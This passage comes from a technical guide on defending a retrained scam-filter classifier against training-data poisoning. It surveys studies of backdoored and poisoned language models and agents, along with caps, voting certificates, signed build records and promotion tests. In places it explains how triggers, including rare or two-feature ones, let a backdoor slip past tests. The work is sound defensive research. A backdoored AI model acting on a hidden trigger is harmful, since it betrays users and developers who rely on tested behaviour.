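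Open-ended questions are closer to real use, and the attack was weaker on them. With up to 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model didn't repeat the invented facts or the false news. With 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The attack was also much weaker under another common method of preference tuning, with rates of 11% for forced choices and 5% for open-ended questions. The insecure code result is more worrying, perhaps because the model could already write such code and only had to be trained to prefer it.

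### Why a percentage can mislead

The earlier finding about 250 malicious documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

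The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

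If an attack's success depends on the number of false reports rather than their share, a claim that "at most 0.5% of training reports are false" gets weaker as the product grows. It allows 500 false reports among 100,000 but 5,000 among a million. The example claim's count of 500 a week is also incomplete, because if each new classifier starts from the previous one, 500 a week adds up to 26,000 over the 12 months the claim covers. The developer should state both a weekly and a yearly count.

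The number 250 isn't a general threshold, though. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command. In single runs, a few thousand documents left only a faint backdoor after all later training, while 200 times as many left a much stronger one. Training a model to perform harder behaviour can evidently require far more poisoned documents.

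Researchers also disagree about what later training does to poison. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether it would survive the tuning that turns a language model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors survived such tuning better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a milder effect, a preference for one named thing over another. After tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift in preference, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

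Adding clean data can even make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and asked it for lists of numbers, using the name Michael in every request. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

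The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so nothing in that data ties the German to the name rather than the task. The ordinary lists provide the contrast needed to learn that link. About 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones were enough to produce the effect, although when the poisoned fraction was very low, extra clean data weakened it again.

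Honest reports could supply the same contrast in the scam filter. If an attacker reports bank scams containing an odd phrase as genuine messages, and honest users correctly report similar scams without it, the phrase separates the two groups. The developer therefore can't clear a suspicious batch of reports by training a model on that batch alone, and has to include the normal data in the test too.

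Percentages remain useful for untargeted harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after training on corrupted text. The loss of quality roughly followed

relative increase in perplexity ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, *ε* is the poisoned fraction, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a developer can't take them from someone else's experiment. The assurance case should limit the fraction for general accuracy and the count for backdoors.

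### Caps, delays and filters

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example from the same user less weight. A cap would make the attack by Hillel and colleagues harder for one person. If each account were limited to five votes, that person would need 20 accounts to cast 100 votes. A cap does little against someone who can easily create false accounts.

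The developer should apply the cap to training examples rather than submissions. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a safety classifier whose developer turns each submission into three or four training examples by generating variants of it. In a pipeline like that, a cap of 500 submissions would let up to 2,000 poisoned examples into training.

A delay gives the developer time to discover a campaign before training on it. If the developer holds reports for two weeks, an attacker who adjusts after seeing each result gets about 17 attempts a year instead of 52. But the filter also learns about new scams two weeks late, so the developer might have staff add urgent examples by hand.

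Removing duplicates keeps an attacker from gaining influence by submitting one message a thousand times. The attackers who misled VirusTotal submitted many similar but not identical files, so the developer also has to detect and remove near-duplicates. But one real wave of scams can produce thousands of nearly identical honest reports. Keeping a few copies from different accounts preserves some evidence of the wave's size.

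With *separate labelling*, someone other than the reporter decides whether the message is a scam, so the attacker controls the text but not the label. Labelling 100,000 reports a week at 20 seconds each would take 556 hours, or the work of about 14 full-time staff. Separate labelling also does not stop clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct.

*Anomaly filters* remove examples that look unusual, but they have a poor record against subtle poison. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for training data that combines several kinds of input, such as images and text. It reports that the filter can miss small sets of poisoned examples or find them only by discarding much clean data. This weakness matters when a few hundred examples are enough to poison a model.

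The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) survived every filter in the study. Even an AI judge with full information about the attack reduced its success only slightly. Paraphrasing every training example worked better, but the attack still succeeded about a third of the time. Filters can make attacks harder, but a developer's assurance case shouldn't rely on them to limit how much poisoned data gets through.

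### Certificates from voting

Some methods give a provable limit instead. The best known divides the training data among many models and lets them vote:

1. The developer uses a fixed formula to assign each report to one of, say, 1,000 groups. The formula depends only on that report.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group, with the random choices in training fixed in advance.
3. For each new message, every model votes, and the most common answer wins.

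One added or deleted report affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the classifier sorts messages into scam, genuine and advertising, and 700 models vote scam, 200 genuine and 100 advertising. Each vote that moves from scam to genuine narrows the lead by two. If *v*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up, the result can withstand

(*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2 = (700 − 200)/2 = 250

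poisoned reports if ties go to the winner, and 249 otherwise. This is a *certificate* for that one message. It holds against any poisoned reports, including clean-label ones and backdoors, because it assumes that the attacker can control every vote that a report touches. A message on which the models are evenly split gets almost no protection.

Splitting the reports into groups reduces accuracy because each model learns from fewer of them. With 100,000 reports and 1,000 groups, each model learns from only 100. If a small bank's customers file 200 reports a week, at least 800 of the models get none of that week's reports. The example claim allows 500 false reports, and with 1,000 groups only a unanimous vote can withstand that many. With 2,000 groups, a vote of 1,500 to 500 would be enough, but each model would learn from only 50 reports.

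The certificate doesn't cover poison in a base model that all the groups share. It also weakens if each week's training starts from the previous week's models, because an attacker who reaches 250 new groups a week could influence all 1,000 within four weeks. The developer can avoid this by starting every week from the same audited version, which again leaves less data to learn from. Assigning all of an account's reports to one group makes the certificate's limit apply to the number of malicious accounts, however many reports each one files.

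Federated versions assign clients to groups in the same way and train one shared model per group, so each malicious client can change at most one vote. One such method, FLCert, lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, and PoisonedFL still defeated it. With 240 fake clients, the attacker could reach most groups unless there were hundreds of groups, and a certificate gives no protection when most groups contain a fake client.

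To withstand 2,000 malicious clients, the example system's phones would need a lead of about 4,000 votes. The developer would have to train a separate model for each of at least 4,000 groups of no more than 500 phones, and every phone would have to run all of these models to check a message. Voting is more realistic for the weekly classifier, if it runs on a server.

### A bound for tuning on preferences

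Chatbot developers can use a different guarantee. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, describe a method that never trains on users' text. The developer makes a small random change to the model, asks users which version they prefer, and records only which version won. An optimisation algorithm uses the result to propose the next change. The attacker can then influence the model only by swinging a majority vote. For comparisons between two versions, they prove that

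chance that the attacker changes the final model ≤ *b* × (2*m* + 1)/√(2π*s*)

where *b* is the number of comparisons, *m* is the largest number of votes that the attacker can change in each one, *s* is the number of votes in each comparison, and π is 3.14.

With 100,000 votes per comparison, ten comparisons and one corrupt vote in each, the bound is 3.8%. With 500 corrupt votes in each, it exceeds 100% after one comparison and so guarantees nothing. A bound of 5% for 100 comparisons with ten corrupt votes in each would require about 280 million votes per comparison. If users are evenly divided, an attacker who sees which version is ahead before choosing a side could succeed about twice as often as the formula allows, so a cautious developer would double the bound.

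This bound, too, is more useful against an attacker with a fixed number of votes than one with a fixed share. More honest votes strengthen the guarantee if *m* stays the same, but if the attacker keeps a fixed share of the votes, *m* grows faster than √*s* and the guarantee gets worse. The method improved two language models on mathematics tests within a few hundred evaluations, but it makes only small adjustments and can't replace ordinary training.

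### Capping the example system's reports

The number of honest reports a cap discards depends on how many each account files. Suppose that in a normal week 40,000 accounts file one report each, 15,000 file two, 4,000 file five and 100 file 100, for a total of 100,000 reports. All of these accounts are honest. The table shows the effect of several caps.

| Weekly cap per account | Honest reports kept | Accounts needed to file 500 false reports | False reports possible from 2,000 phones |
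|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 | Unlimited |
| 5 | 90,500 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 78,200 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 59,100 | 500 | 2,000 |

Even the strictest cap doesn't support the example claim, which allows the attacker 2,000 phones but only 500 false reports a week. With one account per phone, the attacker can file 2,000. The cap also provides little protection if accounts are cheap. At the prices assumed earlier, 500 accounts cost $50, or about $25,000 if each needs its own attested phone.

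The developer could raise the limit in the claim to 2,000 and repeat the attack tests, or it could cap each account at one report and draw a fifth of the accounts at random for each week's training. With the draw, the attacker would get about 400 reports into training and would almost never exceed 500. But the draw would also cut honest reports to 11,820, so the attacker's share would stay at 3.3%. The draw therefore helps against backdoors that need a certain number of examples, but not against attacks on general accuracy.

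The draw doesn't protect small banks either. If 200 customers of one bank each file an honest report, the draw keeps about 40. If an attacker uses all 2,000 phones to file false reports about that bank, the draw keeps about 400, which make up 91% of the bank's training data. For such banks, the developer can skip the draw and have staff label every report. Even during that attack, labelling all 2,200 reports at 20 seconds each would take about 12 hours a week.

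## Controlling data, code and model files in the retraining pipeline

Caps on user reports don't stop someone who can edit the stored reports, change the training program or replace the finished model. To guard against this, the developer must be sure that each step of a retraining run uses exactly what the previous step produced. The developer also needs the *provenance* of every item, a record of where it came from and what anyone did to it.

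### Hashes, signatures and build records

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 64-character code whatever the file's size. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3, and changing one label among 100,000 reports alters the hash just as completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a file's hash still matches the recorded one, the file hasn't changed.

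An attacker who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it. A *digital signature* protects against this. The signer computes it from the hash with a private key, and others check it with the matching public key, as in phone attestation. Without the private key, the attacker can't make a valid signature for the altered file.

A *signed build record* links a model to the files used to produce it. The system that runs the training lists the hashes of everything it read and of the model it produced, then signs the list. An auditor can use the record to trace a released model back to the reports it was built from.

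### One retraining run

The table follows one weekly run of the example system's classifier.

| Step | What the developer records | Who signs | Check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | Hash of the week's file, and the time and account for each report | The collection program | A second program confirms that no account exceeded its cap |
| Clean and label | Every change as a new entry, with the old entry kept | Whoever made the change | A second person reviews the changed labels |
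| Add the public scam collection | Source, version, download date and hash | The employee who approved it | The training system compares the hash with the approved one |
| Load the base model | Supplier, version and hash of each file | The supplier, then the employee who accepted it | The training system verifies both signatures |
| Train | Hashes of the data, code, libraries, settings and new model, and the starting point for random choices | The training platform | The test system recomputes the model's hash |
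| Test | Hashes of the model and test messages, the pass marks and the results | The test system | Someone outside the training team reviews the results |
| Promote and release | Hash of the approved model | Two approvers | The server that runs the classifier verifies both signatures |

Several of these rules come from the NSA's *AI Data Security*, guidance that American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies issued jointly in May 2025. It recommends keeping data in a signed, append-only database. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. The training system should check the database's certificate before every run, and if the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also say developers need to verify and validate a model each time they feed in new data or user feedback, which for this classifier means every week.

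Some of the guidance's other advice is less reliable. It suggests adding clean data until the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that a hundred times more clean data made little difference to a backdoor. It also treats gradual changes in performance as likely ordinary drift and abrupt ones as likely attacks, but an attacker who knows this can poison the model slowly.

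### The main schemes and their status in 2026

A model usually consists of several files, such as its parameters and its settings. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers them all with one signature on a list of their hashes, so an attacker can't swap a file unnoticed. The list can also include datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). As of June 2025, standard fields for the sources of training data were planned but not yet available.

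Someone who steals a long-lasting private key can sign files until somebody notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids such keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a log, so a rogue insider can't secretly sign a model in the company's name, provided somebody reads the log. Sigstore's tool for signing models is still labelled "alpha", meaning early-stage software, in *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the latest version in May 2026.

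Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how hard it is to forge a build record. At Build Level 1, a record exists, but anyone could fake it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the record. At Level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it is building. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the build platform so that it inserted malicious code into each build. The higher levels make this kind of tampering harder. Version 1.2, still current in June 2026, adds a Source track for how people write, review and store code (SLSA, 2025).

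SLSA recommends that build records use in-toto, a general format for signed statements about the steps of a software supply chain. In-toto calls these statements attestations, but they are separate from the attestation of users' phones.

A *bill of materials* is an ingredient list. For ordinary software, it helps users find components with known flaws. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, also have fields for models and datasets. The classifier's list would include the base model, the public scam collection and the week's reports. SLSA compares its rules to the food-safety practices that make an ingredient list credible.

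These schemes originated in ordinary software and fit model training imperfectly. SLSA doesn't require a build record to list every input, and an item's level doesn't depend on the levels of its inputs. A model could therefore have a Level 3 record that omits one of its datasets. Repeating a build elsewhere and comparing hashes is also harder for neural networks, because small differences in hardware or software can change the trained parameters slightly. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a single chain of signatures from the training data to each output. The paper is one person's draft, not a standard, and has an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

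### Poison that signatures catch and poison they miss

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since a named party signed it, but not that the contents were clean at that moment.

Suppose the collection program signs the week's reports on Monday. On Tuesday, an intruder who has reached the storage changes 300 labels from "scam" to "genuine". On Wednesday, the training system recomputes the hash, finds a mismatch and stops. The check catches even subtle poisoning, because any change breaks the match. It is reliable only if the training system reads the same copy it checked and the intruder has not also stolen the collection program's key.

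Suppose that 300 users each file one false report through the app on Sunday. The collection program accepts the reports and signs the file on Monday, and every later check passes. The checks also pass if an employee whose job is to correct labels changes 300 of them and signs the changes as required. The signature identifies the employee, which will help an investigation, but it doesn't stop the run.

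SANS Internet Storm Center reports that in June 2026 an attacker used a compromised employee account at the software company Red Hat to put credential-stealing code into at least 32 software packages. Red Hat's genuine build system had produced the packages, so they carried valid SLSA records. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, every other supply-chain check in the path passed too. The attacker had put a fake release procedure on temporary side copies of the code, so the rules protecting the main copy did not apply. Checking that the record listed the main copy and the approved procedure might have stopped the release. Developers should therefore verify each record's signature and check that it lists the source and release procedure they expect.

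Requiring a second person's approval makes insider attacks harder, and the list of signed changes makes that person's review practical. A reviewer who samples 1,000 of the 100,000 reports at random would expect to see only three of the 300 altered labels, while one who checks the list would see all 300. False reports from ordinary users don't appear in the list, so the developer has to rely on caps and separate labelling for those.

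### Compromised tools and edited models

Attackers can obtain an insider's access through the developer's tools. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole credentials for cloud and build systems whenever Python started, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. A developer can reduce this risk by installing only versions whose hashes it has approved, and by waiting some days before approving a new version. With a Level 3 platform, a malicious package inside the training job couldn't reach the signing key, but it could still alter the model during training, and the platform would then sign the altered model.

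An intruder can plant a backdoor in a model without retraining it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, can be enough in a model that acts as an agent. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) explains that the agent runs the attacker's command when the trigger appears. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect such edits.

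A developer who signs the classifier straight after training and verifies the signature before release will catch any edit made in between. The server should likewise sign each saved copy, or *checkpoint*, of the federated model and verify it before the next round starts, because an edit to one checkpoint carries over into later ones.

A signature doesn't help if the supplier's checkpoint was already poisoned when it was signed. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on someone else's computer. A malware scan may miss this kind of poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model file from malicious behaviour the model has learned. The joint guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate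 that a supplier's data contain no known compromised material, but such a certificate doesn't cover poison the supplier hasn't discovered.

### Web datasets that change after listing

Many public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Developers download the images themselves, perhaps years after the maintainer made the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this delay by buying expired domains and replacing the images.

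"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that in 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets it examined. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The paper simulated attacks that replaced only 1,000 of the dataset's images, or 0.00025%, before training a model. These attacks made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time and made a safety filter flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time. The paper found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack in practice.

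Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits to Wikipedia quickly, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. An attacker who edited each page just before the snapshot captured it could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles. That estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on editing. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

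After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released later in 2023 had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested taking pages in random order, or holding each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. With a one-day hold, editors could reverse about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% in five minutes. In May 2025, the joint guidance still described both kinds of attack as viable threats.

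Hash checks can discard a lot of good data. In 2023, 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably changed harmlessly, for example through resizing.

If the example system's public scam collection were a list of links, downloading the messages again for every weekly run would give an attacker 52 chances a year to poison the data. The developer should download them once, have staff check them, and train from that stored copy until someone approves a new one. Privacy or copyright law may restrict keeping copies, which is one reason maintainers publish lists instead of the data.

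### Finding a bad source and the releases it reached

Provenance can also help a developer find poison that passed every check. Purdue University's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a method that IBM researchers developed for models that retrain regularly:

1. Group the data by some feature of its origin that the attacker can't fake.
2. Set part of the data aside at random for evaluation.
3. For each group, train one model on all the training data and another without that group.
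4. Test both models on the evaluation data, leaving out the group's own examples.
5. Discard the group if the model trained without it does better.

In fraud detection, someone can lie about whether a payment was fraudulent but can't change which account it went through. Testing whole groups of examples works better than testing single examples because a single example rarely changes a model measurably. The method assumes that attackers control only a few sources.

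The developer of the example system could group reports by the month in which each account enrolled. With 48 monthly groups, it would train 49 models, one on all the reports and 48 that each leave out a different group. If a group is too small to matter, chance determines whether the model trained without it does better, so the last step could discard nearly half of the harmless groups. The developer should discard a group only if leaving it out improves the model by at least a set minimum.

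The method is also weak against backdoors. Ordinary evaluation messages don't contain the trigger, so removing the poison may not improve the score. An attacker can also spread the poison across groups. If 250 false reports are enough for a backdoor and the attacker files 1,000, split evenly across four groups, 750 remain after any one group is left out.

Once the developer identifies a bad source, the build records show which releases it reached. Suppose staff discover in week 30 that certain accounts filed false reports in weeks 10 and 11. If every classifier starts from the same audited model and learns only from that week's reports, only versions 10 and 11 used the false ones. If each classifier starts from the previous version, all 21 versions from 10 to 30 are suspect. The developer needs the list of possibly affected versions before choosing an old one to restore. It should also check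 whether any of the false reports became test messages or entered the root dataset, because they could then have distorted the results for other versions.

### What federated privacy leaves unrecorded

For the shared model, the developer can't keep most of these records. Each phone's messages stay on the phone, so the server can't store or hash them. With secure aggregation, it can't record individual updates either. If it also discards device identities, as Google did for Gboard, it can't list afterwards which phones took part. The developer then can't retrain the model with a suspect phone excluded, or trace that phone's influence.

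The joint guidance recommends tracking where data came from, as well as using federated learning and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without revealing their data to one another. It doesn't explain how to reconcile tracking with these privacy methods. The server can still record its program, settings and aggregation rule, the number of replies, and the combined update and checkpoint from each round. Those records could show that the model changed suddenly in round 6,000, but not which phone caused the change. The public log in Google's newer system lets outsiders inspect the process, but not the training examples.

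A consortium of hospitals can provide more provenance than a federation of phones, because each hospital can keep the data it used in each round and sign a hash of it. An auditor can later check that the data matches the hash, but would have to repeat the training to confirm that the update came from that data. For phones, the developer should record the missing provenance as an open defeater in the assurance case.

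### Pipeline controls and the evidence for them

The assurance case has to cover every control in the table. If evidence concerns a single release, the judge should choose which one, so that the developer can't prepare it specially.

| Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Complete list of inputs | The release's bill of materials, compared with the files that the training job actually opened |
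| Protection of stored data | A drill in which someone alters one stored label and the next training run stops |
| Responsibility for changes | A signed entry and a second reviewer's name for every changed label and line of code |
| Outside datasets | Source, date, hash and approver, and evidence that training reads the stored copy and not the live web |
| Bought base model | The supplier's signature and statement about its data, and the developer's own test results |
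| Software tools | Exact versions with approved hashes, and the waiting period for new releases |
| Training platform | Its SLSA level or an equivalent assessment, and a list of everyone with administrator access |
| Signing keys and logs | Who or what can use each key, when it expires, who reads the log and what they last investigated |
| Test messages and pass marks | A list of people who can change them, with nobody from the training team on it |
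| Promotion | Matching hashes for the tested, approved and released model, with two approvers' signatures |
| Tracing | A timed exercise in which staff start from one bad source and list every release it reached |
| Gaps in federated records | A list of what the server can't record, and the control that the developer relies on instead |

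## Testing a retrained model before release

A false report that gets past the caps and the pipeline checks affects the retrained model. The developer's last chance to stop it before release is the *promotion test*, the set of checks that decides whether the new version replaces the current one. A good promotion test detects a general loss of accuracy and, with enough data, damage to a particular bank, but it is much weaker against backdoors.

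### Five steps

For the example system's weekly classifier, the developer could run these steps in order and stop at the first failure.

| Step | What the developer does | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out test | Runs the new version on 10,000 labelled messages that never enter training | Untargeted poisoning, faulty code, badly labelled batches | Harm confined to a few messages |
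| 2. Subgroup results | Counts misses separately for each listed bank and each language | Poisoning aimed at one bank | Harm to groups that nobody listed or that have few test messages |
| 3. Comparison | Runs the current version and the last audited version on the same messages | Sudden drops and slow decline | Faults that all the versions share |
| 4. Live trial | Uses the new version for 1% of users for a week | Crashes, and trouble with messages unlike those in the test set | An attacker who waits for the full release |
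| 5. Sign-off | Two approvers compare the results with pass marks set before training | Skipped steps, lowered pass marks, odd results that nobody explained | Anything the other steps didn't measure |

The first step, checking the retrained model's ordinary accuracy, is simple but useful. Fenaux and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker has to preserve this accuracy, because otherwise the developer would notice the drop and not deploy the model. Earlier experiments showed that attackers often manage this, but it takes more skill than ruining the model's accuracy.

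The held-out messages become a less reliable test the more the training team uses them. After 52 weekly tests, the team will have picked settings that happen to suit those 10,000 messages. The developer can keep a second set that the team never sees and use it only for audits.

### How many test scams each bank needs

Under the example claim, the filter's miss rate for scams imitating any one bank can be at most 5 percentage points higher than the audited version's. If the test set contains only five scams for a bank, each missed scam raises the measured rate by 20 points, so the result is a poor estimate of the miss rate for scams that customers receive.

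A common rule blocks a release only if the test shows a statistically significant drop in performance. This rule passes almost any model when there are few test messages, because a small test rarely shows a significant drop. A safer rule requires the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate has risen by less than 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this a *non-inferiority test*.

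The table shows how this rule works for a new version that is exactly as good as the audited one. It assumes the two versions disagree on 10% of each bank's scams, with each version catching half of these, and that results for different banks are independent.

| Test scams per bank | Largest measured rise that passes | Chance that an equally good version fails for at least one of 40 banks |
|---|---|---|
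| 100 | None (it has to score 0.2 points better) | Almost certain |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 93% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 points | 2% |

The developer therefore needs about 1,000 scams per bank, or 40,000 in total. Some small banks may not attract that many different scams in a year. For those banks, the developer can set a looser limit or record in the assurance case that the test can't support the claim.

### Small losses that add up

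The example claim measures harm against the last fully audited version because small weekly losses add up. If each weekly version is allowed to miss up to 0.2 percentage points more scams than the one before it, the increase could reach 52 × 0.2 = 10.4 points in a year. A filter that missed 10% of scams at the start of the year could miss 20.4% by the end. An attacker could cause this decline by filing a few false reports each week, but it could also happen by accident.

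With the fixed baseline and the claim's limit of 2 points, such a filter reaches the limit after ten weeks, and the test blocks the eleventh version. The developer should also keep the weekly comparison, because a sudden loss of 1.5 points is worth investigating even though it is within the limit.

Developers should compare a new version with the audited model on the same recent messages, not just with the audited model's old score. Scams change, so a new version may score worse this month only because this month's scams are harder, and running both models on the same messages removes that effect. But the audited model also gets out of date. If it now misses 30% of recent scams, a new version that misses 32% would pass the comparison, so the developer also needs a fixed limit on the share of scams a new version can miss.

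The same problem can recur more slowly across audits. If every yearly audit accepts a baseline 2 points worse than the last, the filter loses 10 points in five years. The auditor should therefore also compare the proposed baseline with the original one.

Retries also weaken the test. A version slightly too poor to release might still have a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the team retrains with new random settings after each failure and gets equally poor versions, the chance that one passes within five attempts is 67%. The sign-off should therefore cover every failed attempt as well as the one that passed.

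### Agreeing the pass marks with a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a worked-out system for approving future changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, FDA reviews the planned changes once, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

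1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patient. It also states how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and update the device, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

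The guidance asks the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model, and the test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

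One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that raises an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and a detection rate within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% of cases and the margin is 2 points, so the lower 95% confidence limit for the new version's detection rate must be above 88%. A new version that detects 89.5% of cases would pass with a lower limit of 88.4% from a large test, but would fail with a lower limit of 87% from a small one.

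In another version of the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this improvement because the plan doesn't include it.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA could then seize it or seek an injunction. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that FDA issued a new final edition of the guidance in August 2025, and manufacturers should check that edition for details. Other countries may follow. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for such plans.

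The 2024 text contains little about attackers. One of its many example questions concerns controls to prevent unauthorised manipulation of the data, including "malicious addition or deletion of data", and another covers cybersecurity during updates. The performance questions cover high-risk patient groups and challenging cases, but not hidden triggers. A backdoored model could therefore meet every acceptance criterion if the backdoor left ordinary results unchanged.

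A scam filter's developer can still use this method. The plan for the weekly classifier might allow retraining on new reports but not a new base model or a new category of message. It would specify the 2-point and 5-point limits and the audited version. The developer would also have to add tests for deliberate attacks.

### Why a backdoor passes

Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that occurs in one message in 100,000. The chance that a random test of 10,000 messages contains it at least once is

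1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%

The developer would need about 300,000 test messages for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. Even then, the test would probably include only a few messages with the phrase. If the filter misses 10% of scams anyway, those few errors would not stand out unless somebody noticed what the messages had in common.

Some triggers never occur in ordinary data. Fenaux and colleagues call a trigger artificial if the attacker adds it to the input, like a white square in the corner of an image. For the scam filter, it could be a string of characters that nobody has ever typed, so no random sample of past messages would contain it, however large. After the release, the attacker can put the string in every scam.

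An attacker can also design a backdoor that activates only when two features appear together. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical backdoor in a coding model that requires signs of an American codebase and a particular company's name, so that it stays dormant in the developer's own tests. If each feature occurs independently in one message in 1,000, both occur together in one in a million. The developer would then need to test about 3 million messages for a 95% chance of including one with both features.

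A perfect test score doesn't rule out poisoning either. If the filter makes no errors on 10,000 random messages, its true error rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because at that rate an error-free test would happen only 5% of the time. A trigger that occurs in 0.001% of messages could cause an error every time and still add far less than 0.03% to the error rate. The limit also applies only to messages like those sampled, so it gives no information about how the filter handles an artificial trigger.

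The live trial covers more messages but adds little protection. If 20,000 users receive ten messages a day, the classifier handles 1.4 million in a week, and about 14 contain the phrase that occurs once in 100,000 messages. If users report one missed scam in 20, the developer would expect less than one report even if all 14 were scams that the filter missed. The attacker can also wait until the trial ends before sending any scams containing the phrase.

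### Looking for backdoors directly

The developer can test suspected targets. For the filter, staff could write new scams for each bank and add phrases that an attacker might use. Trying every possible phrase becomes impractical as the phrases get longer. With 20,000 common words, there are 400 million two-word phrases. A filter that checks 10,000 messages a second could test one scam message with each of those phrases added in about 11 hours. Doing the same for three-word phrases would take about 25 years.

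Taking candidate phrases from the reports is more efficient for the weekly classifier. Software can list phrases that are common in messages marked as genuine that week but rare in earlier weeks, insert each one into known scams, and check whether the verdict changes. Staff then need to review only the phrases that change it. This doesn't work for the shared model, because its training messages stay on the phones.

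*Comparing successive versions* needs no labels. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and examines the messages on which they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of a million messages, staff have 5,000 to read, which takes about 28 hours at 20 seconds each. The trigger that occurs once in 100,000 messages would appear in about ten of the million. Grouping the disagreements by shared phrases might bring those ten together. A backdoor already in the old version causes no disagreement, so the developer should also compare the new version with the audited one.

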